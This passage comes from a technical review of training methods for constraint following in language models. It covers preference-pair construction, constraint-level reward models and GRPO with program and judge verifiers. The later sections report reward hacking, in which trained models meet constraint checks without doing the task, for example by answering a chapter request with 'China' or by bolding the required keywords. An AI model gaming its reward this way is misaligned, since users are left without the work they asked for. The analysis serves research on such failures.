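| None | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, original GPT-4 labels | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Zephyr's own samples, ArmoRM | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr's own samples, RewardAgent | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

On Zephyr's own samples, RewardAgent's pairs raised IFEval by 5.5 points and CELLO by 7.6 points more than ArmoRM's pairs did. On UltraFeedback, the IFEval gain was only 0.8 points and CELLO fell by 0.7. With 541 prompts, an IFEval score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.8-point gain could easily be due to chance.

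The source of the responses may explain the difference. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of varying quality, so one response may be so much better than another that almost any scorer would pick it. Eight samples from one model are more alike, so a small difference, such as a broken word limit, is more likely to decide which is best. Peng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Peng and colleagues write that RewardAgent's pairs "consistently outperform" UltraFeedback's original labels. With UltraFeedback responses, this holds on five of their seven benchmarks but not on CELLO or MT-Bench. The gains on IFEval and CELLO probably come mostly from RewardAgent's constraint checks, but the experiment can't confirm this because RewardAgent also checks facts, and they didn't train a model on pairs selected with the constraint checks alone.

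Training on UltraFeedback responses gave the highest IFEval score, but training on new responses generated by Zephyr gave a clearly better result on CELLO. A developer who cares only about hard constraints would therefore have gained little from generating new responses.

### From few constraints to many

Researchers can also build pairs by adding constraints one at a time. In *Step-by-Step Mastery*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 1,500 simple instructions, added up to five constraints to each, and had GPT-4o answer again after each addition. This resembles deletion in reverse, because the response to the shorter instruction is a natural one to reject.

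The response written before a constraint was added isn't always worse than the one written after, though. One of the paper's instructions asks for a description of quantum physics in under 100 words that includes "wave function" and "superposition state" and avoids complex formulas. The next version adds that the description should be easy to understand. The earlier response already explains both terms simply, while the later one is also simple but omits both required terms.

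Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new response with the best one so far. The winner became the chosen response for the current instruction, and the loser became the rejected one. On 100 instructions, always ranking the newer response higher gave a Kendall's tau of 0.847 with human rankings. Using GPT-4o's comparisons raised tau only to 0.862, so most of the agreement came from the order in which the constraints were added.

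The result was 17,043 preference pairs. Training began with the pairs that had one to three constraints and moved on to those with four or five. This approach of going from easy to difficult examples is called curriculum learning. The researchers also added the standard fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − log π(chosen | instruction)

The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. The extra term counteracts this.

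The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The FollowBench columns give the percentage of instructions for which the model met every constraint. Each level adds one constraint.

| Training | FollowBench, levels 1–3 | FollowBench, levels 4–5 | FollowBench, all | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 44.9 | 51.7 | 74.3 |
| Fine-tuning, no comparisons | 59.5 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 73.8 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's winners | 57.3 | 44.8 | 52.3 | 75.4 |
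| DPO, no curriculum | 58.8 | 44.6 | 53.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO, few constraints to many | 59.9 | 46.8 | 54.6 | 78.5 |

The ordering added 1.5 points on FollowBench and 0.1 on IFEval. Most of the IFEval gain came from DPO, whatever the order. The FollowBench gain is largest at levels 4 and 5, as one would expect if practice on simpler instructions helps with harder ones. But the gain is small, and Ren and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

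They also compared their pairs with pairs whose instructions had all their constraints from the start. Adding constraints one at a time raised the FollowBench average from 53.5% to 54.6%. The score rose from 42.4% to 48.9% at level 4 but fell from 47.6% to 44.6% at level 5. Such large changes in opposite directions at neighbouring levels suggest that much of the difference is noise.

### Training a reward model without labels

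Later work from the same group dropped the judge model and used the order of the constraints as the label. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) and the later *Instructions are all you need* use this method to train a reward model that scores one soft constraint at a time, and they use programs to check the hard constraints.

Suppose an instruction has n constraints, c_1 to c_n. Let o_k be the response to the version with the first k constraints, and o_0 the response to the original request. The reward model f takes a response and one constraint, and returns the probability that the response meets it. For each constraint, training uses two examples:

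- o_k with c_k, labelled 1
- o_(k−1) with c_k, labelled 0

The loss is binary cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability on the first example and a high one on the second:

L = −Σ [log f(o_k, c_k) + log(1 − f(o_(k−1), c_k))], summed over k from 1 to n

Suppose the model gives o_4 and o_3 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 of satisfying C4, the fourth constraint. The loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.7, or about 0.58. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores, this loss depends on each score, so the model learns to estimate whether a single response satisfies the constraint.

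The design also removes some shortcuts. If all the constraints are soft, o_3 appears once with the label 1 (for C3) and once with the label 0 (for C4), so the model can't infer the label from its style alone. Each constraint also appears once with each label. Only the outputs o_0 and o_n appear with just one label each.

#### When the assumption fails

The two papers state the key assumption differently. *Instructions are all you need* claims only that o_k follows c_k more closely than o_(k−1) does, while *Beyond the Trade-off* claims that o_k is likely to satisfy c_k and that o_(k−1) does not. The labels of 1 and 0 match the stronger claim, which is sometimes false.

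In the quantum physics example, the earlier response was already easy to understand, so its label of 0 would be wrong. The later response dropped two required terms, but this wouldn't affect its label, which concerns only whether the response is easy to understand. In an ordinary preference pair, either problem could make the wrong response the chosen one.

Labels of 1 are most likely to be wrong when constraints conflict. The list of constraint types that the researchers gave GPT-4o includes a "contradictory" type, whose example combines a five-character quotation with a length of 1,000 words.

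A simple model shows how much wrong labels matter. Let a be the share of responses labelled 1 that really comply, and b the share of those labelled 0 that do. If the reward model could detect compliance perfectly and nothing else, the loss would be lowest when it gave:

- a / (a + b) to a response that complies
- (1 − a) / (2 − a − b) to one that doesn't

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the compliant response scores 0.75 and the non-compliant one scores 0.13. The compliant response scores higher whenever a is greater than b, so the weaker assumption is enough to rank them correctly. But if most responses meet the constraint unprompted, with b = 0.8, the scores become 0.53 and 0.33. Meeting the constraint then adds little reward, although the user may care about it just as much.

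#### Agreement with people

Three computer science students ranked the responses in 50 groups from the training data. Each group had one instruction with five constraints and five responses, written with one to five of the constraints. Kendall's tau between the students' rankings and the assumed order was 0.94, so about 97% of response pairs were in the same order in both.

This figure supports the weaker assumption but provides little evidence about the stronger one, because the students ranked whole responses by how many constraints they met and didn't check whether o_(k−1) already met c_k. The comparable figure in *Step-by-Step Mastery*, without GPT-4o's comparisons, was 0.847, or about 92% of pairs in the same order. Errors may therefore be more common than 0.94 suggests.

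The trained reward model agreed with people much less than its training data did. In another test, it ranked responses in 50 groups, again with five in each. The table compares the model with two other scorers.

| Scorer | Kendall's tau with people | Time per group |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, judging each constraint | 0.748 | 37.1 seconds |
| Constraint-level reward model (7B) | 0.612 | 0.3 seconds |
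| Bradley-Terry reward model (7B) | 0.488 | 0.4 seconds |

The gap between 0.94 and 0.612 is unsurprising because the first figure relies on knowing which constraints each instruction contained, whereas the reward model has to judge compliance from the text. On groups with four constraints, the reward model's lead over the Bradley-Terry model was only 0.627 to 0.593. Its clearest advantage is that it was more than 100 times as fast as QwQ-32B.

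*Instructions are all you need* also reports a version trained on human labels, which reached 86.1% accuracy on held-out examples, compared with 85.3% for the version trained without human labels. If the test set was a tenth of the 14,058 training examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the two versions performed about equally well. The paper doesn't state whether people labelled the test examples. If the test labels came from the order of the constraints, they would contain the same errors as the training data.

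The method relies on an outside model, GPT-4o, to write the constraints. The reward model receives only the response and the constraint, not the original request, so it might detect that an answer suits a ten-year-old but not that it explains air conditioners when the user asked about heat pumps.

### Pairs from related instructions

Li and colleagues propose Cross-Relational Preference Learning (CRPL), which extends alteration to less extreme changes. They argue that earlier methods either ignore how the original and altered instructions are related or use only altered instructions that contradict the original. CRPL uses four relationships, which the table applies to C1. The last three columns give lengths of answers that would satisfy both limits or only one.

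| Relationship | Altered limit | Both | Original only | Altered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | at most 80 words | 70 | 100 | none |
| Looser | at most 200 words | 110 | none | 140 |
| Partial overlap | 100 to 160 words | 110 | 90 | 140 |
| Disjoint | at least 150 words | none | 110 | 180 |

Partial overlap gives four pairs. Under the original limit, the 90-word and 110-word answers each beat the 140-word one. Under the altered limit, the 140-word and 110-word answers each beat the 90-word one. Comparing 110 words with 140 requires the model to learn more precisely where the limit lies than comparing 115 with 220 does.

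These four pairs also bring back a shortcut. A model could get three of the four right without using the instruction by always ranking the 110-word response first, the 90-word response second and the 140-word response last. With contradictory limits, it could get only half right. Combining the relationships and using many instructions with different limits should both weaken this shortcut.

#### Checking the regions

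CRPL requires checking which instructions each response satisfies. The language model DeepSeek v3.1 writes a program to check each hard constraint, and Li and colleagues keep the program only if it runs and passes at least five of six test cases. They compared this approach with two alternatives on responses to 108 IFEval prompts, using IFEval's checks as the reference.

| Checking method | Compliant responses passed (of 81) | Non-compliant responses passed (of 27) |
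|---|---|---|
| One program per constraint | 66 | 0 |
| One program per instruction | 47 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 52 | 4 |

Separate programs passed no response that broke a constraint, so the chosen responses are probably reliable. But the programs wrongly failed 15 of the 81 compliant responses (19%). If a program wrongly fails a response on the original instruction and the response satisfies the altered one, CRPL could use it as a rejected response even though it complies with both instructions.

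#### Results

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on 12,000 pairs from each method. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the model met every constraint. CRPL has two rows because they built its pairs from two sets of instructions.

| Training pairs | IFEval | Ai2 IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 |
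| From Complex to Simple | 74.1 | 27.6 | 51.6 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 52.5 |
| CRPL, IFEval instructions | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| CRPL, Ai2 IFBench training instructions | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 |

Rejection sampling pairs passing responses with failing ones, and AutoIF does the same with instructions and checking programs that a language model writes.

The 90.7% is impressive but overstates how well CRPL works, because Li and colleagues trained on 433 IFEval prompts and tested on the other 108, which use the same 25 types of constraint. On Ai2 IFBench, the same model scored 32.0%, less than a point above AutoIF. With 294 test prompts, the standard error is nearly 3 points, so there is no sign that these CRPL pairs taught the model to handle unfamiliar constraints better than AutoIF's did.

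The comparison with rejection sampling is also confounded by which models generated the responses. In that baseline, the chosen responses came from DeepSeek v3.1 and the rejected ones from Qwen2.5-7B, so the model being trained could reduce its loss by imitating DeepSeek's style. CRPL largely removes this shortcut because both responses came from DeepSeek. Part of CRPL's lead may therefore come from using one model for both responses rather than from using related instructions.

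Li and colleagues also ran a version in which the model being trained wrote all the responses. With IFEval instructions, CRPL averaged 57.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for UltraIF and 52.8% for the untrained model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was much smaller, at 59.3% to 57.3%. One of the four benchmarks consists of instructions that CRPL altered, which probably favours CRPL.

Removing any one relationship lowered the IFEval score from 90.7% to between 82.9% and 85.9%. Removing contradictory instructions lowered it most, but the differences between the four relationships are within sampling error because there were only 108 test prompts. The paper doesn't say whether the reduced datasets were topped up to 12,000 pairs, so some of the loss may come from having less data.

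The gain on IFEval disappeared with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 89.4% before training on CRPL pairs from IFEval instructions and 89.1% after. Its score on Ai2 IFBench rose from 25.6% to 29.6%, so the pairs may still help where the model has more room to improve.

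## What reinforcement learning on constraint rewards produces

In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes new responses throughout training, whereas the responses in preference pairs are fixed before training begins. Verdicts on whether the new responses meet the constraints determine which kinds of response become more common, so a violation that a verifier overlooks can spread.

### From verdicts to an update

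Most recent projects use GRPO. If response i in a group sampled for one instruction gets reward r_i, its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. It also limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from the starting model.

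Suppose the reward for the heat-pump request is the average of two scores. A response scores 1 on the first if it meets all the hard constraints (C1 to C3), and 1 on the second if it meets the soft one (C4). The last two columns show the effect if a judge model misses the unexplained term "condenser" in the third answer.

| Answer | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage |
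|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 words, suits a child | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| 140 words, suits a child | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| 110 words, unexplained "condenser" | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| 200 words, full of engineering terms | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.51 |

After the error, training reinforces the third answer as strongly as the compliant one. It also discourages the 140-word answer, although the verdicts on that answer were correct. If the judge overlooks "condenser" every time, later groups will contain more answers that use it, and each will get the same undeserved reward. An error that raises every reward in the group equally does no damage, because subtracting the mean removes it. But if all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy model learns nothing from that instruction.

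RL can learn from instructions that would never produce a preference pair. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts with DPO and with GRPO, using the same programs to check constraints. When the starting model had already been trained with DPO, further DPO gave 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO gave 89.7%. On Ai2 IFBench, the scores were much closer, at 29.3% for DPO and 30.6% for GRPO. To build the DPO pairs, they sampled five other models, which met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts. More than half of those successes came from prompts with a single constraint, and 2% from prompts with five. GRPO can learn from harder prompts because partial compliance earns partial reward. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because GRPO also trained each model on its own responses.

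### VerIF

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind RewardAgent, uses a reward of the kind in the example above. Programs check the hard constraints, a reasoning model judges the soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The paper first compares several verifiers on Tsinghua IFBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs each verifier ranked correctly.

| Verifier | Rejected response breaks only hard constraints | Rejected response breaks only soft constraints | All pairs |
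|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Most of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties count as errors. RewardAgent breaks ties with a preference score, which may help explain its much higher score of 75.5%. Even so, the table is good evidence that programs and judge models detect different violations.

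The training data, called VerInstruct, comes from constraint back-translation. Llama 3.1 70B described the style, content and format of existing responses, and scripts measured their length. Another language model wrote a program to check each hard constraint, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read the programs. The dataset has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. In total, 77.7% of the constraints are soft. This figure counts every format constraint as soft, although the paper lists format as hard elsewhere.

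Peng and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on this data. The first was Tulu 3 SFT, an Ai2 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The second was a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table also includes the finished Tulu 3, which Ai2 built from Tulu 3 SFT using about 271,000 preference pairs and RL on hard constraints.

| Model | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
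|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| Tulu 3 SFT with VerIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| Finished Tulu 3 | 79.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.9 | 32.7 | 16.9 | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with VerIF | 75.6 | 41.9 | 26.5 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

VerIF improved both models on every benchmark. VerInstruct contains only single-turn English instructions, but the gains extended to multilingual conversations (Multi-IF) and system prompts (SysBench). The IFEval scores are probably a little too high because the researchers also used IFEval to choose which version of each model to keep. VerIF did no better than the finished Tulu 3 on FollowBench and CFBench, both of which include soft constraints.

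The training did little harm to general ability. Tulu 3 SFT improved from 78.8% to 83.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The R1 model dropped by about a point on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges general chat quality.

To find out which part of the reward mattered, Peng and colleagues retrained Tulu 3 SFT with parts of it removed or replaced.

| Reward during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
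|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Programs for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft ones | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Checking only hard constraints produced the lowest-scoring of the trained models on all three benchmarks, and on CFBench it scored below the untrained model. Peng and colleagues suggest this happened because most constraints in the data are soft. Training may also have taught the model to ignore soft constraints. The paper describes only a change in checking, so the soft constraints presumably remained in the instructions, but the model got no reward for meeting them.

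### Training on hard constraints alone

Seven months later, *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the same dataset. The researchers trained four models on hard constraints alone, on soft constraints alone, and on a mixture. Programs checked the hard constraints and Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise.

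The first three score columns in the table show averages across all five benchmarks in the study. The last three show averages across only CFBench and FollowBench, the two that include soft constraints.

| Model | Hard, all five | Soft, all five | Mixed, all five | Hard, last two | Soft, last two | Mixed, last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
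| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 39.3 |

On the five-benchmark average, hard-only training beats mixed training for two models and trails it for two, with differences of at most 0.6 points, contrary to the abstract's claim that it "consistently" outperforms mixed training. It beats soft-only training for all four models, but three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints. On the other two, its lead is at most 1.5 points, and for Llama it is slightly behind. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

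CFBench and FollowBench also contain hard constraints, and Zeng and colleagues count a response as successful only if it meets all of its constraints. A model that learned to keep to word limits could therefore score higher without getting better at tone. They don't report soft constraints separately, so their results don't show that skill at hard constraints transfers to soft ones. In their study, training on hard constraints worked about as well as training on the mixture, and it didn't require running a judge model.

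The number of constraints may also have affected the comparison. Zeng and colleagues say that 22.3% of VerInstruct's instances have hard constraints, but in the original paper that figure is the share of all constraints that are hard. With about six constraints per instruction, very few instructions would contain only hard ones. The researchers don't explain how they made the split, but if they divided each instruction's constraints into two sets, the hard-only version would average 1.4 constraints and the soft-only version 4.8. An all-or-nothing reward is much harder to earn with five constraints than with one or two.

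The same ambiguity might explain the conflict with VerIF. A model trained on instructions that contain only hard constraints has no unrewarded soft constraints to ignore. The studies also used different starting models and reward formulas, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### How much the judge's errors matter

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weaker results from soft constraints to judge models that miss violations. To measure this, experts labelled 200 instances, half with hard constraints and half with soft ones. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses that each verifier detected.

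| Verifier | Hard, one pass | Soft, one pass | Soft, separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 81.2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.1 | 33.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.6 | 20.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.2 | 12.3 | 39.3 |

Qwen3-32B, the judge used in training, missed about four out of five soft violations when it graded all the constraints together. The figures are uncertain because each is based on only the non-compliant responses in a set of 100 cases, but the gap between Qwen3-32B and Gemini is too large to dismiss.

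In another experiment, the researchers deliberately added errors to the program checks by setting a response's reward to 1 with probability p, regardless of the correct reward. Results held up to a p of about 10% and declined beyond that. The researchers also estimated the noise in the rewards for soft-only and mixed training. At the same estimated noise level, all three kinds of training gave nearly the same IFEval score, which supports their claim that reward errors matter more than the type of constraint.

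Random errors are probably less harmful than a judge's habitual errors, though, because a policy model can learn to write the kind of answer that a particular judge wrongly passes. So training might only tolerate a habitual error rate much lower than 10%.

Zeng and colleagues also found that models trained only on soft constraints earned about 4% more reward than those trained only on hard constraints but scored about 2% lower on the tests. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. The evidence for reward hacking is weak because the two rewards measured different constraints, and the soft ones may have been easier to satisfy by the judge's standards.

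#### Whether a better judge would reverse the result

A better judge would probably make soft constraints more useful. In VerIF, replacing Qwen2.5-72B with QwQ-32B as the judge raised the IFEval score by 7.6 points and the Multi-IF score by 5.5, but the CFBench score by only 1. The specialised judges in IF-Critic and TinyJudge also produced better policy models than large general judges did. Zeng and colleagues themselves write that a wider range of constraints should help when the rewards are accurate.

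The paper's best method keeps some soft constraints. It first removes instructions that earned no reward during a pilot run, then limits each remaining instruction to one soft constraint. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% across five benchmarks with ordinary mixed training, 62.7% with the first step alone, and 64.8% with both steps.

The first step produced most of the gain, but it doesn't address the judge's main weakness. If a judge wrongly passes every response to an instruction, those responses get high rewards and the instruction stays in the data. The step mostly removes instructions on which every response scores 0, which provide no training signal for GRPO anyway. The gain may therefore come from training more on useful instructions, with more accurate rewards contributing only the last two points or so. Zeng and colleagues didn't apply the same filter to hard-only training, so it's also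 unclear whether the remaining soft constraints helped.

This method reportedly reduces training time by 58%. That figure compares single training steps on the 32B model, which fell from 19.6 minutes to 8.2, and leaves out the pilot run.

None of these studies settles the question, because none trained on the same instructions with increasingly accurate judges and compared each result with hard-only training.

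### Meeting the constraints without doing the task

The one-word answer "Refrigerator" meets C1, C2 and C3. A judge might also pass it on C4, since a ten-year-old knows the word. If the reward counts only the four constraints, it gives no extra credit for explaining the heat pump.

Policy models learn to exploit constraint rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train models on the constraint types from IFEval and on IFTrain, a set of 29 new checkable types. Their Tulu 3 model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on Ai2 IFBench, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices and sets a minimum length and several required words. The response only repeats the required words in bold.

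The damage was mostly to the quality of ordinary answers. The same model's maths score on GSM8K barely changed (84.3% before and 83.2% after). Zeng and colleagues calculate a 76.8-point fall on GSM8K for another model from this work, but this doesn't measure harm from constraint rewards. They compare that model's score of 15.3% with the 92.1% of a model that isn't its starting point, which was a base model with no post-training.

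Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem with an ordinary reward model. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6. The paper describes the drop in instruction following as slight, but the Ai2 IFBench score fell to 30%, losing about three-quarters of its earlier gain. Some of that loss may come from other changes to the training setup.

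The formula also only partly solves the original problem. With one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that complies gets 2, a useless answer that complies gets 0.5, and a good answer that breaks the constraint gets 0. The repeated keywords would still outscore a helpful answer that missed the constraint.

#### Putting the task in the reward

Goldstein and colleagues reproduced the collapse on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on IFTrain shortened the median answer to held-out prompts from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 0.8 of the reward. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered only "China" and received the full reward.

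The prompts in their own dataset, LIFT-Train, are requests for documents on given topics, and the reward includes the main task. A typical constraint requires one section to discuss the origins of the ice hockey world championships, and a judge model checks whether it does. For documents with an outline, 90% of the reward comes from these content checks and the other constraints within sections, and 10% comes from following the outline. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words throughout training, and no answer scoring at least 0.8 had fewer than 30 words.

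The next table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B after 180 steps, as percentages.

| Benchmark | Before RL | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| Ai2 IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on LIFT-Train prevented the collapse, but little of the improvement transferred to other benchmarks. The large gain was on LIFT-Bench, which comes from the same generator and uses the training reward as its score. Gains on the other four benchmarks were about a point or less. The small losses on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench after training on IFTrain could also be due to chance, so the shrinking answers are much better evidence of reward hacking than the benchmark scores.

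The judge in LIFT accepted 45 of 78 texts (58%) that humans had labelled non-compliant, even though it was given only the relevant part of each document. When given the whole document, it accepted 68. Such a judge can apparently still prevent one-word answers, which are easy to recognise as failures.

Goldstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the content checks. As a control, they trained on LIFT prompts without an outline, which resemble IFTrain's prompts in form, and again the answers didn't collapse. But the topics still differed from IFTrain's, which come from real chats. A cleaner comparison would train on the same LIFT prompts with and without the content checks in the reward.

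#### Losing the solution while meeting the constraints

A reward that counts only constraints can also miss subtler failures. In their study of interference, Qi and colleagues measure SustainScore, the share of tasks a model solved without constraints that it still solves when constraints are added. One test required solutions to maths problems to include between 1 and 16 keywords. Averaged over eight models, the responses met more than 94% of these constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. A program that checked only for the keywords would have rewarded many of the wrong solutions.

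The size of the loss depended on the task and the constraint. When one constraint was added to a coding task, models kept 70.0% of their successes if the constraint concerned keywords, 73.9% if it concerned length and 87.4% if it concerned structure. Keyword and length constraints are natural choices for RL because they are the easiest for a program to verify, but they caused the largest losses in code. High scores on a constraint benchmark did not prevent such losses. GPT-4.1-mini followed 90.9% of the instructions in IFEval but kept only 50.8% of its successes on code when given five constraints.

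These models weren't trained for the experiment, so the results don't show that constraint rewards cause the problem. Qi and colleagues compared models built on the same base and found that those trained with RL on maths kept more of their successes than those fine-tuned on long reasoning. They call this comparison preliminary, and the RL rewarded correct solutions rather than compliance. Measuring SustainScore before and after training on VerInstruct or IFTrain would be more informative.

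Their attention analysis found that models attended more to the constraints while writing failed solutions than while writing successful ones, which suggests a possible mechanism. Zeng and colleagues found that hard-only training reduced attention to the constraints and increased it to the rest of the request, whereas soft-only training did the reverse. If attention to constraints causes the failures, hard-only training should reduce them, but the models trained on IFTrain, which also contains only hard constraints, neglected the task. Both attention results are correlations and may have little to do with the models' errors.

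### Wider checklists and implicit constraints

Another approach is to reward the model for meeting longer checklists written by experts. AdvancedIF, from Meta, has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 criteria each, and the checklists in Surge's ComplexConstraints are longer. According to Goldstein and colleagues, both projects found that training on such criteria also improved results on benchmarks outside the training data. Surge's result is a vendor's claim, and neither project has released its training data, so both results are hard to check independently.

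None of these training experiments isolates the effect of implicit constraints. In VerInstruct and IFTrain, the constraints appear in the instruction. A checklist such as Surge's also includes requirements that the user left unstated, but a gain from training on the whole checklist doesn't show how much the unstated requirements contributed.

LIFT comes closest to testing woven constraints. Its structured prompts list constraints under each section, while its "flat" prompts have no outline and state the constraints in running prose. Training Qwen3-32B on structured prompts alone raised its score on flat ones from 0.604 to 0.805, and training on both kinds raised it to 0.896. Training on listed constraints therefore seems to help with constraints in prose. However, constraints in flat prompts apply to the whole response and are far fewer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

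The flat prompts also use fixed templates, so they sound less natural than real requests. Goldstein and colleagues tried having a language model rewrite the opening of each prompt to sound more like a user. The model sometimes followed the constraints instead of passing them on, and returned a request written in capitals or in German with emoji. The researchers left this step out of the released data.

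Their code can also present constraints as a bulleted list. A researcher could use it to train one model on listed constraints and another on the same constraints in prose, with the same reward, and test both on naturally worded requests. For unstated constraints, the equivalent experiment would train two models on the same instructions but remove the unstated constraints from one model's reward. It would also need test requests with no unstated constraints, to check whether a model had learned to impose limits nobody wanted.
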